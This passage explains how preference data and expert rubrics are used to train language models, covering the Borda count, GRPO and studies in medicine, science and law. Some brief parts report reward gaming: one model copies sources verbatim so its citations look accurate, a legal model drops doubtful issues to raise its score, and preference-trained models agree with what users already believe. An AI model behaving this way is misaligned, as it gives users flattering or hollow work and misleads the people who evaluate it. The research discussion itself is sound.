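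### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who made the choice, their mood or the instructions they were following. Whether each of our lawyers worries more about termination or price is also hidden context, because the reward model is given only the question, the drafts and the choice.

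Their main result concerns what a Bradley–Terry fit does with such data. It ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any score.

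The Borda count favours the majority's choice when there are two drafts, but may not when there are three. Suppose the developer adds a draft that advises telling Brackley after the sale completes. The six lawyers who favour a waiver think this is the worst option, since Brackley could then terminate with nothing left to negotiate. The other four think it is better than asking first, which could hold up the sale.

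| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| Ask first against keep quiet | 6 to 4 |
| Ask first against tell afterwards | 6 to 4 |
| Keep quiet against tell afterwards | 10 to 0 |

Asking first beats each of the other drafts, but it has 12 wins in total and keeping quiet has 14. The fitted scores put keeping quiet ahead by about 0.3. Including a draft that no lawyer would send has reversed the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting rules in machine learning, lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other head to head. For a developer, this means the winner can depend on which other drafts were compared.

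The example also shows why a lawyer might misreport a preference. If the six claimed to prefer telling Brackley afterwards to keeping quiet, keeping quiet would fall to 8 wins and asking first would lead with 12. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw on earlier work on voting to conclude that people can have a reason to misreport. This matters most when experts know how the developer will use their choices and care about the result.

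Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students who rate its answers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's grants for low-income students. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

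Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Ratings of how much each answer helps would do better, although they warn that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the reward model learns an average and a spread for every answer. The draft about the waiver might have a fairly high average and a wide spread, from which the developer could tell that something missing from the model's input is affecting the choices.

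They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions, one asking for the more helpful answer and the other for the more harmless one. In the version with an average and a spread, the answers' text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores on the helpful data and 0.77 on the harmless data, but 0.53 when they combined the two. The drop revealed the mixed instructions without anyone labelling them.

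A developer can also score each answer by the low end of its range, which favours answers that few people would strongly object to. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, the ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1 per cent of the time. Using low-end scores cut this to 20.3 or 13.4 per cent, depending on the version, but accuracy on ordinary requests fell by about two points. The developer still can't tell from a wide range who disagrees or why.

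*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on who gave each label in a dataset, so that it can predict how each of those people would judge a new item. A developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system reports how its members would probably vote. Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries to decide whether comments were toxic, and their choices changed 14 per cent of the decisions. For the founder's question, a developer might fill most of the seats with lawyers who have negotiated outsourcing contracts. Somebody still has to justify that choice, but other people can see it and challenge it.

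A more direct approach is to fit a separate judge to each expert. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 scores from specialists on about 300 product ideas, each written by a language model and based on a patent. The specialists scored qualities such as technical validity, novelty and market size, and their agreement was often close to chance.

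The experts agreed more when the researchers looked only at which ideas each expert put in the better half. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the experts have different but consistent standards. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because two people who each chose half the ideas at random would still overlap by about a third on the study's measure, and some of the results were not far above that.

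They then had language models predict an expert's scores. One judge saw up to nine examples scored by that expert, and another saw examples scored by other experts. The table shows how much the half that each judge scored higher overlaps with the half that the expert scored higher, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Quality | Judge shown other experts' scores | Judge shown the same expert's scores |
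|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.747 | 0.780 |
| Technical validity | 0.594 | 0.714 |
| Innovativeness | 0.759 | 0.715 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.718 | 0.725 |
| Need for the product | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Market size | 0.567 | 0.648 |

The judge fitted to one expert did better on five of the six qualities. This measure compares each expert's scores only with that expert's own median, so the advantage can't come just from learning that an expert marks strictly. On a second measure of overlap, the same judge did worse on competitive advantage and innovativeness. A judge given only the written scoring guide often did little better than chance, so the guide alone was not enough to predict how these experts scored. These results don't show which expert was right about an idea, and a judge fitted to a careless expert would reproduce that carelessness.

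Other methods change how the policy is trained. The usual penalty both keeps the model close to the reference model and keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues separate these two effects, so a developer can preserve the six-to-four split without tying the model closely to the reference model. In their experiments, the best results came from a setting between ordinary training and an exact match to the proportions, because answers got worse when the model was too varied.

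Even matching the proportions exactly may not help the founder. If a model recommended a waiver 60 per cent of the time, six founders in ten would get advice to ask Brackley for one, four would get advice to keep quiet, and none would learn that lawyers disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues on similar grounds that disagreement should stay visible within each answer. It adds that models trained on human preferences tend to agree with what the user already believes, so a founder who hoped to keep quiet might be told that silence is best.

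The remedy is for the model to give both views in one answer, which researchers call Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train models to do this. A lawyer could also write such an answer, or add a rubric criterion that rewards explaining both the risk of asking and the risk of keeping quiet, which all ten lawyers might vote for.

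### When a single standard is better

Preserving every expert's view is a poor policy where a wrong answer can kill someone. If eight physicians in ten would send a patient with chest pain to hospital, a chatbot should not tell one such patient in five to stay at home. A single standard also gives a hospital or regulator something fixed to check a model against. Some of the dissent may be error, and Slocum and colleagues note that favouring the majority can help in that case.

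The case for keeping dissenting votes is that the majority can be wrong, and nobody can examine discarded votes later. Gordon and colleagues add that using majority voting is already a choice about whose judgment counts, though developers usually don't notice they are making it. Experts disagree on safety-critical questions too. In HealthBench, emergency referrals had a disagreement rate of 25.8 per cent, one of the highest among the seven groups of criteria. A developer who wants a single standard for these referrals has to choose it, because the physicians didn't agree on one.

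*Position* (2026), a paper on which human values AI should follow, proposes an objective floor that applies to everyone, with different views allowed only on legitimate trade-offs above it. The founder's case is easy to divide this way. The model should always say that Brackley can probably terminate, and present the waiver as a choice with risks on both sides. Other cases are harder because experts can disagree about whether the floor covers a question.

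A developer can investigate a split before deciding how to handle it. It could give the ten lawyers any missing information, such as how happy Brackley is with the service, and have them vote again. A few weeks later, it could ask them the same question without showing them their earlier answers. Lawyers who change their minds for no reason are probably inconsistent, and averaging their votes loses little. If the same four still advise silence when they have all the facts, the developer should keep their view and ask them to explain it in writing.

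## Training on rubrics in medicine and science

Once the lawyers have settled on a rubric, a developer can use it to train a model. Much of the published research on this is in medicine and science, where large collections of questions with answers already existed.

### One round of training

In each round, the policy writes several answers to a question, often 8 or 16, and a grader's verdicts on the criteria give each answer one reward. The program then compares the rewards and updates the policy. It often does this with a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which judges each answer against the policy's other answers to the same question. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives the comparison as

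$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose the policy writes drafts A, B and C about Varley's lease, and a fourth draft that only states the sixty-day deadline. The lawyer's rubric gives them 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the normalized scores are 0.73 for A and C, 0.24 for B and −1.70 for the fourth draft. Draft B warns about a rent clause that doesn't exist, but the update makes it more likely because it scored above the group's average. If the fourth draft had also scored 0.7, the update would have made B less likely.

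*CoCA* (2026) points out that every token in an answer shares this one number, so training reinforces or discourages the accurate quotation and the invented clause in draft B equally. The model can learn which part was at fault only from many other groups, in which drafts with inventions tend to score lower than similar drafts without them.

### Rubrics that models wrote from reference answers

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this loop on about 20,000 medical questions, half of them about diagnosis, and about 20,000 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from the question and its reference answer. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The average was about 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

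The medical instructions required criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. One sample criterion rewards an answer for naming a CT scan without contrast dye as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. This requirement makes grading more reliable, but leaves out qualities that only a doctor would recognise.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, which wrote 16 answers to each question. They tried two ways of grading the answers with GPT-4o-mini. In one, it judged each criterion separately and a program added up fixed weights, from 0.3 for an optional criterion to 1.0 for an essential one. In the other, it read the whole rubric and rated the answer from 1 to 10.

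They compared both with simpler rewards. The medical test was 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which a model graded against the physicians' criteria. The science test was GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions scored only on the option chosen.

| Reward used in training | Medicine (HealthBench) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.0818 | 30.3% |
| Rating of the answer alone | 0.2489 | 34.1% |
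| The same general criteria for every question | 0.2472 | 34.9% |
| Rating against the reference answer | 0.3155 | 37.8% |
| o3-mini's rubric, one criterion at a time | 0.2559 | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o's rubric, one criterion at a time | 0.2979 | 30.3% |
| o3-mini's rubric, read as a whole | 0.3107 | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o's rubric, read as a whole | 0.3194 | 36.6% |

The best medical result, 0.3194, is 28 per cent higher than the 0.2489 from ratings without a rubric. But rating answers against the reference answer reached 0.3155, achieving about 94 per cent of that gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the grader the information in a good answer, and turning that answer into a rubric added little.

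The science results are less clear. The best rubric result's lead over the reference answer was smaller than its standard deviation across four test runs, which was about four percentage points. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 36.0 per cent without any of this training.

In both fields, rating an answer against the whole rubric at once worked better than scoring each criterion and adding up the scores. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a grader balances the criteria for each question better than fixed weights do. The grader made one overall judgment with the criteria in view, like the lecturers whom Bloxham and colleagues recorded. But the grader's opinions then affect the reward, and nobody can see how much each criterion counted.

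### Where the expert judgment came from

Scale AI, the data company where Gunjal and colleagues worked, says in its summary of the research that the most effective rubrics had "expert guidance". This means that the model writing the rubric was given a reference answer from a human expert or a stronger model. No expert wrote or weighted the criteria in the main experiment. The results show that a rubric can work as a reward, but they give little evidence of what an expert's own rubric would add.

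A smaller experiment in the same paper addresses that question more directly. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model in several ways, using about 3,500 HealthBench examples with rubrics written by physicians and model answers vetted by clinicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers | 0.204 |
| Rating of the answer alone | 0.239 |
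| Rating against the expert answer | 0.317 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the expert answer | 0.320 |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 0.348 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the expert answer | 0.359 |

The physicians' rubrics and the ones a model wrote from the expert answers are best treated as tied, because the difference between them is small (0.011) and has no reported margin of error. Both did better than rubrics a model wrote without the expert answers.

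There are several possible explanations. A physician's worked answer may contain most of the judgment the physician would put into a rubric, and a model can extract it. A 7-billion-parameter model may also have so much to learn about basic completeness and caution that any reasonable rubric helps it. If so, finer points of medical judgment would matter more for a stronger model. The grader was also a small model and may have been unable to apply the physicians' subtler criteria.

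Imitating the expert answers gave the lowest score, but this may have more to do with the test than with worked solutions. HealthBench awards points for covering items on a list, and the physicians in Zheng and colleagues' study met only about a third of the items on similar lists. A model that copies physicians closely would probably score low too.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested which parts of a model-written rubric mattered, using whole-rubric ratings. Removing the weights barely changed the score (0.3756 without them, 0.3723 with them). Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 0.3562, and using general criteria for every question lowered it to 0.2898. Leaving out the pitfalls raised it slightly. They suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter, and that this often takes human intuition and expertise. An expert's weights might still help, since a model chose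 the weights in this test and the grader could weigh the criteria itself without them.

### Physicians' criteria and models' criteria

Models trained on the two kinds of rubric did equally well in that experiment, but the rubrics may still reward different things. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared physicians' rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions with rubrics written by a 14-billion-parameter model. By an automatic measure of similarity, the model's rubrics missed 56 per cent of the physicians' criteria, and 56 per cent of the model's criteria matched none of the physicians'. Giving the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions first lowered both figures to about 41 per cent. Some of the apparent misses may be differences in wording.

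Physicians can write criteria that account for who is asking, which a model's list may leave out. In one example, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric takes off 10 points for advising certain manoeuvres used when a baby's shoulder is stuck, because a person in labour can't do them to herself. The model's list of ten criteria, written without examples, covers urgent transfer and warning signs but not who would carry out the advice.

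The physicians' rubric also has problems. It gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, and takes off 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. The same sentence could therefore gain 7 points and lose 10. The physicians may have disagreed, or one of them may have been careless.

The model's worse mistake was to write all five of its negative criteria as descriptions of good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency. The grader adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, so an answer that did everything right would earn 17 points and lose 17. Reversed signs like these may partly explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own. A developer could catch the error with a quick check, but training on the uncorrected rubric would reward answers for playing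 down an emergency.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tried to improve model-written rubrics without asking experts to write any. Their method has GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for a question. A program keeps the draft whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. Language models then look for missing requirements, partly by writing bad answers that the rubric would fail to catch. They also remove criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet.

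To compare the result with expert rubrics, the researchers collected answers to each question from eight models and ranked them with both rubrics. The rank correlation averaged 0.388 on HealthBench and 0.516 on law and finance tasks. Dhole reports a correlation as high as 0.545 on HealthBench, but that figure compares scores across different questions. GRPO depends on the order of answers to the same question, so 0.388 is more relevant to training.

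Tkachenko and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, another small Alibaba model, on 1,204 HealthBench questions with rubrics from their own method, and tested it on 500 others against the physicians' criteria. Its score was 20.5 per cent higher than before training, and 0.0315 higher than that of the same model trained on rubrics from the best rival method (95 per cent confidence interval 0.021 to 0.043). A language model applied the physicians' criteria, and the advantage held when two other models re-graded the answers. The researchers did not train a model on the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how those would have compared.

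Rubrics that agree only modestly with the physicians' can raise scores on the physicians' criteria this much because training covers many questions. Errors that differ from one rubric to the next partly cancel out, while the effects of anything the rubrics reward consistently add up. Physicians and models probably agree on general habits, such as mentioning warning signs and saying when to seek help. A physician's observation about one patient is more likely to be lost, because it appears in one rubric and may never come up again.

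These medical results are all benchmark scores from a model that checks answers against a list of criteria. They don't measure whether doctors would prefer the trained model's answers.

### Research plans from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did ask practitioners in their study of research planning, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They wanted a model to propose a sound plan for a given research goal. Running experiments to test a plan would be slow and expensive, and in medicine could be unethical, so they took their criteria from papers reporting completed research.

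One language model read each paper and wrote a research goal, a rubric and a reference plan. Another chose the best version and cut the rubric to ten criteria. The grader was a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, the model Goel and colleagues were training. Only the grader could see the rubric, so checking a plan was easier than writing one. A criterion counted as met only if the plan satisfied it and the relevant part broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and giving reasons. In early runs the plans grew much longer, so the team strictly limited their length.

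Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours on the evaluation. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70 per cent of research goals, and found the trained model's plans sounder and more likely to lead to good results. They also approved 84 per cent of the criteria that the language models had extracted.

This is good evidence that training on a rubric can produce work that practitioners prefer. But the experts read the plans without carrying them out, and the comparison was with the same model before training, so the study doesn't show how a different training method would have done. For medical papers and for new papers in other sciences, a panel of language models judged the plans. Scores rose by 12 to 22 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because the judges were not practising researchers.

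The criteria record what one group of scientists did, which may not be the only good way to reach the goal. In one example, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of the criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Another is that the plan should use trial and error to imitate how people learn to use tools, which looks like the paper's own method. A plan that solved the problem in another way would lose that point, much as draft C lost points for an approach the lawyer had not foreseen.

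### Rubrics that change with the model

A fixed rubric is harder to write for long research reports, because the model searches the web and may find things that the rubric's writer didn't know. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write such reports with rubrics that changed during training. For most questions, a language model first searched the web and wrote some permanent criteria from what it found. At each training step, it read the answers and search results of the model being trained and proposed new criteria for strengths the rubric had missed and for common faults. One common fault was copying passages word for word from sources to make the citations look accurate.

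The program dropped any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same, and kept those whose scores varied most. The rubric therefore focused on the qualities that distinguished the model's good reports from its bad ones at the time.

Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 16,000 examples of research that GPT-5 had carried out, then trained it on the changing rubrics. The table shows its scores before and after the second stage. All four tests use criteria that people wrote or checked.

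| Test | After fine-tuning | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearchBench (general topics) | 39.0 | 45.4 |

The average rose from 53.9 to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research system, though some of OpenAI's scores come from small samples or from other researchers. The table also doesn't separate the effect of changing the rubrics from the effect of training on any rubrics. As with HealthBench, the scores measure how well reports meet written criteria, not whether scientists found them more useful.

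Shan and Shao warn that changing the rubric and the policy together can create a feedback loop in which the criteria drift. An expert who reviewed the rubric only before training would then not know what it rewarded by the end. A developer could also have the expert read the final criteria, or a sample of those the program added during training.

### Weighting criteria by how well they separate answers

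Many criteria have no effect on a given update. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that 52 to 81 per cent of criteria, depending on model and dataset, had the same verdict for every answer in a group. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so it cancels out when GRPO compares the answers. Several methods from 2026 therefore give more weight to criteria whose verdicts differ between answers.

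*RuACT* (2026) includes a simple version as a point of comparison, which multiplies each weight by

$$a_j = 1 + 4\eta\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j), \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of the current answers that satisfy criterion $j$, or avoid the fault if it is a penalty. If four answers in eight do so, the weight goes up by half. If seven do, it goes up by about a fifth. Because no weight can rise by more than half, a criterion that the expert made twice as important as another stays ahead of it.

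Yazdani and colleagues go further and replace the expert's points altogether. They treat criteria like exam questions, each with a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good answers from bad. A small network estimates both from the text of the question and criterion, and updates its estimates during training. The probability that an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is then

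$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $b_j$ is the difficulty, $a_j$ here is the sharpness, and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, after allowing for the fact that extreme values are unlikely. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards, since failing an easy criterion is strong evidence of a poor answer and meeting a hard one is strong evidence of a good answer.

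With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this method raised the average share of criteria met on four medical, scientific and general datasets from 73.4 per cent under ordinary GRPO to 75.1 per cent. A language model judged the criteria, and each method had only one training run. With two other models, the difference was 0.2 points or less in either direction. The practical benefit may be less judging, because the same estimates can be used to choose which criteria to check. Judging only half of them gave an average score within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging.

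The method assumes that all the criteria in a rubric measure one underlying quality. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with real trade-offs might need several. A medical rubric could also penalize recommending a dangerous dose, an error that thorough and careless answers might make about equally often. The network would then give this criterion little influence because it is a poor indicator of overall quality, although a physician would probably give it the largest penalty in the rubric. A developer could avoid this by keeping the physician's weights for safety criteria and adjusting only the rest.

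## Training on rubrics in law

The medical and scientific studies relied heavily on reference answers, which are harder to rely on in law. A legal question can have several defensible answers, and experts who mark the same answer often disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on grading written legal answers and describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. Under German law, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently, even if the examiner would have decided differently.

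*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two answers to Chinese legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 86.9 per cent of the time, and 91.8 per cent when it could also see a reference answer. The reference raised its accuracy by nearly nine points on extracting information and predicting court decisions, but by only two points on analysing evidence and disputed issues. Two of the five models did worse on drafting when they saw the reference. The researchers favoured tasks with fairly clear criteria, so reference answers would probably help less with the questions lawyers argue about.

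The result of a case is also poor evidence of the quality of the legal work. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a family claiming on a life insurance policy. Two analyses predict that the insurer will win, but only one considers whether the death met the policy's conditions for an accident. A lawyer would find that one more useful, because much of legal skill lies in spotting such issues and weighing the arguments on each. A reward for predicting the result correctly would not distinguish the two analyses.

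### Turning judgments into rubrics

Lee and colleagues used court judgments to build rubrics that cover the issues as well as the result. Suppose that Brackley terminates the services agreement after the share sale, Orrin sues, and the court rejects the claim. The judgment would give a tree like this one, in which each entry pairs a party's argument with the court's conclusion:

| Issue | Argument | Court's conclusion |
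|---|---|---|
| Root | The termination was invalid | Claim dismissed |
| 1 | Control of Orrin changed | Accepted |
| 1.1 | The founder kept control by keeping 60 per cent | Rejected |
| 1.2 | The fund can direct management through its three directors | Accepted |
| 2 | Brackley gave too little notice | Rejected |

The model being trained sees the facts and the claim, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. A grader then checks whether the reasoning covers each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. The score out of ten is

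$$\text{score} = 5F + \frac{2C + 3K}{N}$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the predicted order is right and 0 if it is wrong, $N$ is the number of issues below the root, $C$ is how many of them the answer covers, and $K$ is how many it covers and decides correctly. Three answers to Orrin's case would score as follows:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Predicts dismissal and gives no reasons | 5 |
| Predicts dismissal and is right about issues 1 and 1.2, but misses the others | 7.5 |
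| Covers all four issues and is wrong only about notice, so predicts that Orrin wins | 4.25 |

Lee and colleagues gave the order half the points because the task is to predict it. As a result, a lucky guess can score higher than a thorough analysis with one mistake. Someone training a model to advise clients might prefer to give more weight to the issues.

Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model, wrote these rubrics, rather than lawyers, by extracting the facts and issues from 24,406 Korean district court judgments. The researchers corrected the rubrics for the 300 test cases but left those for the 24,106 training cases unchanged. Of 50 training cases they inspected, they judged one unanswerable and three partly answerable because the published judgments had gaps.

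They also left out cases where the judge had discretion over the result, such as how much to award for pain and suffering. That makes the trees more reliable, but it removes many of the cases where lawyers have to weigh competing considerations. A judgment also deals mainly with what the parties argued, so an answer would get no credit under the tree for a good argument that neither side had thought of, just as draft C got none under the lease rubric for dealing with the missed deadline.

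To check the grading, two groups of Korean lawyers separately marked answers to 44 cases. Their scores agreed closely, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Leading models' agreement with the lawyers was between 0.62 and 0.74. The models were more lenient and sometimes treated similar but distinct legal concepts as the same. The lawyers judged only whether an answer matched the tree, not how good it was.

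### Training on the issues and on the order

Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with the reinforcement learning loop described in the last section. One run used the full score above as the reward, and the other gave ten points for the right order and nothing otherwise. Before training, the model averaged 4.02 out of 10 on the test cases. Training on the order alone raised this to 4.31, and training on the full score raised it to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a model about seven times as large that had not had this training.

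The model trained on the full score also predicted the order correctly more often than the model trained only to predict it. One possible reason is that scoring the issues gives a model credit for the parts of a wrong answer that were right, whereas scoring only the order gives every wrong answer zero. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Lee and colleagues did only one run with each reward, due to cost, and a language model did the scoring.

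After training on the full score, the model also decided issues correctly more often but covered fewer of them. This is odd, because the formula gives points for covering an issue even when the conclusion is wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid doubtful issues, since a mistake on one can lead to a mistake on the larger question above it. A lawyer who did this would serve a client badly, but half the points depended on the order, so dropping an issue that put the order at risk may have raised the model's score.

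Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and past decisions raised its average by about 0.4 points and improved its coverage. It may therefore have missed some issues because it did not know the law.

### General standards of legal quality

An issue tree belongs to one case. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, developed criteria for Chinese legal writing that apply to many tasks. Legal experts helped by listing what a good answer needs and by comparing models' answers with reference answers to find common errors. The result has three parts:

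- **Style** covers precise terms, neutral language and clear sentences.
- **Element** covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision.
- **Chain** covers whether the steps of reasoning are complete, correct, in order and free of repetition.

A program scores style by comparing an answer with 1,000 real judgments on features such as sentence length and use of legal terms. This rewards writing like a judge, which would be a poor way to write to the founder. A language model scores the elements without seeing a reference answer. Either a program or a model scores the reasoning, depending on the task.

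Such scores often tie, so instead of using them directly as rewards, Cai and colleagues turned them into pairs of better and worse answers and trained a separate reward model for each part. These pairs have the form of pairwise comparisons, but no lawyer chose between the answers. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The reward came either from the new reward models or from a simpler rule based on whether the final answer was right or, for style, on overlap with the wording of a reference text.

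| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element (out of 100) | Chain (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.32 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| Then the simpler rule | 8.43 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Then the new reward models | 8.54 | 66.7 | 56.4 |

The large gain is on Element, which covers tasks such as naming the right statute and charge. The gain on Chain over fine-tuning is less than half a point. As in the Korean study, rewarding only the final answer improved a model less than also rewarding what led to it.

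It is less clear that the legal taxonomy caused the improvement. When Cai and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several answers, a general reward model did better than their legal one on Element (68.0 against 66.3) and almost as well on Chain (50.2 against 50.5). They did not report training the legal model with the general reward model. They also relied on benchmark scores, so the results don't show whether lawyers would prefer the trained model's work.

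*Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a much looser check. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice legal questions, giving 0.9 points for the right option and 0.1 for the right format. Another model rated the legal validity of the reasoning as 0, 1 or 2, depending mainly on whether it agreed with the standard answer, and each rating point added 0.1 to the reward. An answer with the wrong option could therefore earn at most 0.3, however sound its reasoning, while one with the right option could earn 1.0 with reasoning rated 0. The trained model scored an average of 6.6 per cent higher than the model it started from on two Chinese legal benchmarks. It had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the gain can't be credited to the validity check.

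### Criteria written by lawyers

Neither of these systems used criteria that lawyers had written for the question at hand. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) provides 9,092 such criteria for 500 legal tasks, and also includes 600 tasks in finance. Like the work of Gunjal and colleagues, it came from Scale AI. Everyone who contributed to the legal part had a law degree. They based the questions on their own work or on what clients ask, and about half are the kind a non-lawyer would ask.

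Each rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria, with a median of 17. For each criterion, the lawyer chose one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a weight within that level. Across all levels, the weights run from +10 to −10. Choosing the level first was meant to make the weights more consistent. A second expert reviewed the work, and then an independent expert marked each criterion as valid or not. In law and finance together, the experts agreed on 93.9 per cent of the criteria. This is good evidence that the criteria are sensible but weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because missing criteria are hard to spot.

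Agreement was lower when experts applied the criteria. Two experts graded the same answers to 101 tasks, and their agreement on whether each criterion was met was 0.589 on a similar scale. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as they did with each other, at 0.603, and became the grader. The lawyers in the Korean study agreed more closely, but that figure compares total scores rather than individual criteria, and their criteria came with the court's conclusion to check against.

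The best model in November 2025 scored 0.50 out of 1 on the legal tasks and 0.37 on the hardest 250. Newer models would probably do better. Akyürek and colleagues built the set as a test and did not train a model on it. They also did not check whether lawyers prefer the answers that score highest. JudgmentBench is a reason not to assume they do, because lawyers' rubric scores in that study barely recovered the intended order of the drafts.

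### What brings a grader closer to human markers

A grader has to apply a lawyer's criteria roughly as a lawyer would, or training will reward the wrong answers. Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to bring a model's marks closer to those of human markers. In one study of German exams, GPT-5's agreement with human markers on public-law scripts was 0.58 when it had only the question and the answer, and 0.91 when it also had the sample solution and the grading scheme. In criminal law, agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.60. However, the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. The study covered only 87 scripts.

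GPT-5 graded four final exams from American law schools. When it had the professor's rubric, its marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, higher than with a bare prompt. Asking it to score each part of the rubric separately brought no further improvement. Yes-or-no criteria also produce more agreement than finer scales, though Nagl points out that this is partly because they discard information.

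Several things lower agreement:

- **No guidance for the task.** Open models that marked German criminal-law answers without a sample solution or rubric produced marks almost unrelated to the human ones.
- **Rubrics written by models.** These usually do worse than experts' rubrics, and having a model elaborate a human rubric also lowered agreement.
- **Answers that take another route.** A model with a reference solution disagreed with human markers most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning.
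- **Fundamental errors.** A model gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three draft judgments that a Polish examination committee had failed with 8 to 37 points, although it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

The last two matter most for training, because the model being trained produces many unusual answers and serious mistakes. Nagl found no study that tested whether an automatic grader gives credit for a defensible alternative.

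Even a careful rubric writer would find it hard to score answers that reach different conclusions. Suppose a rubric gives four points for deciding whether control of Orrin changed and six for explaining what follows if it did. An answer that argues persuasively that control did not change has no reason to discuss the rest, so it can get at most four points out of ten. If it is marked out of four instead, it can get full marks while skipping the analysis worth six. Nagl would have the examiner decide in advance how to score each route and personally mark any answer that takes an unforeseen one, but no examiner is there to mark such answers during training.

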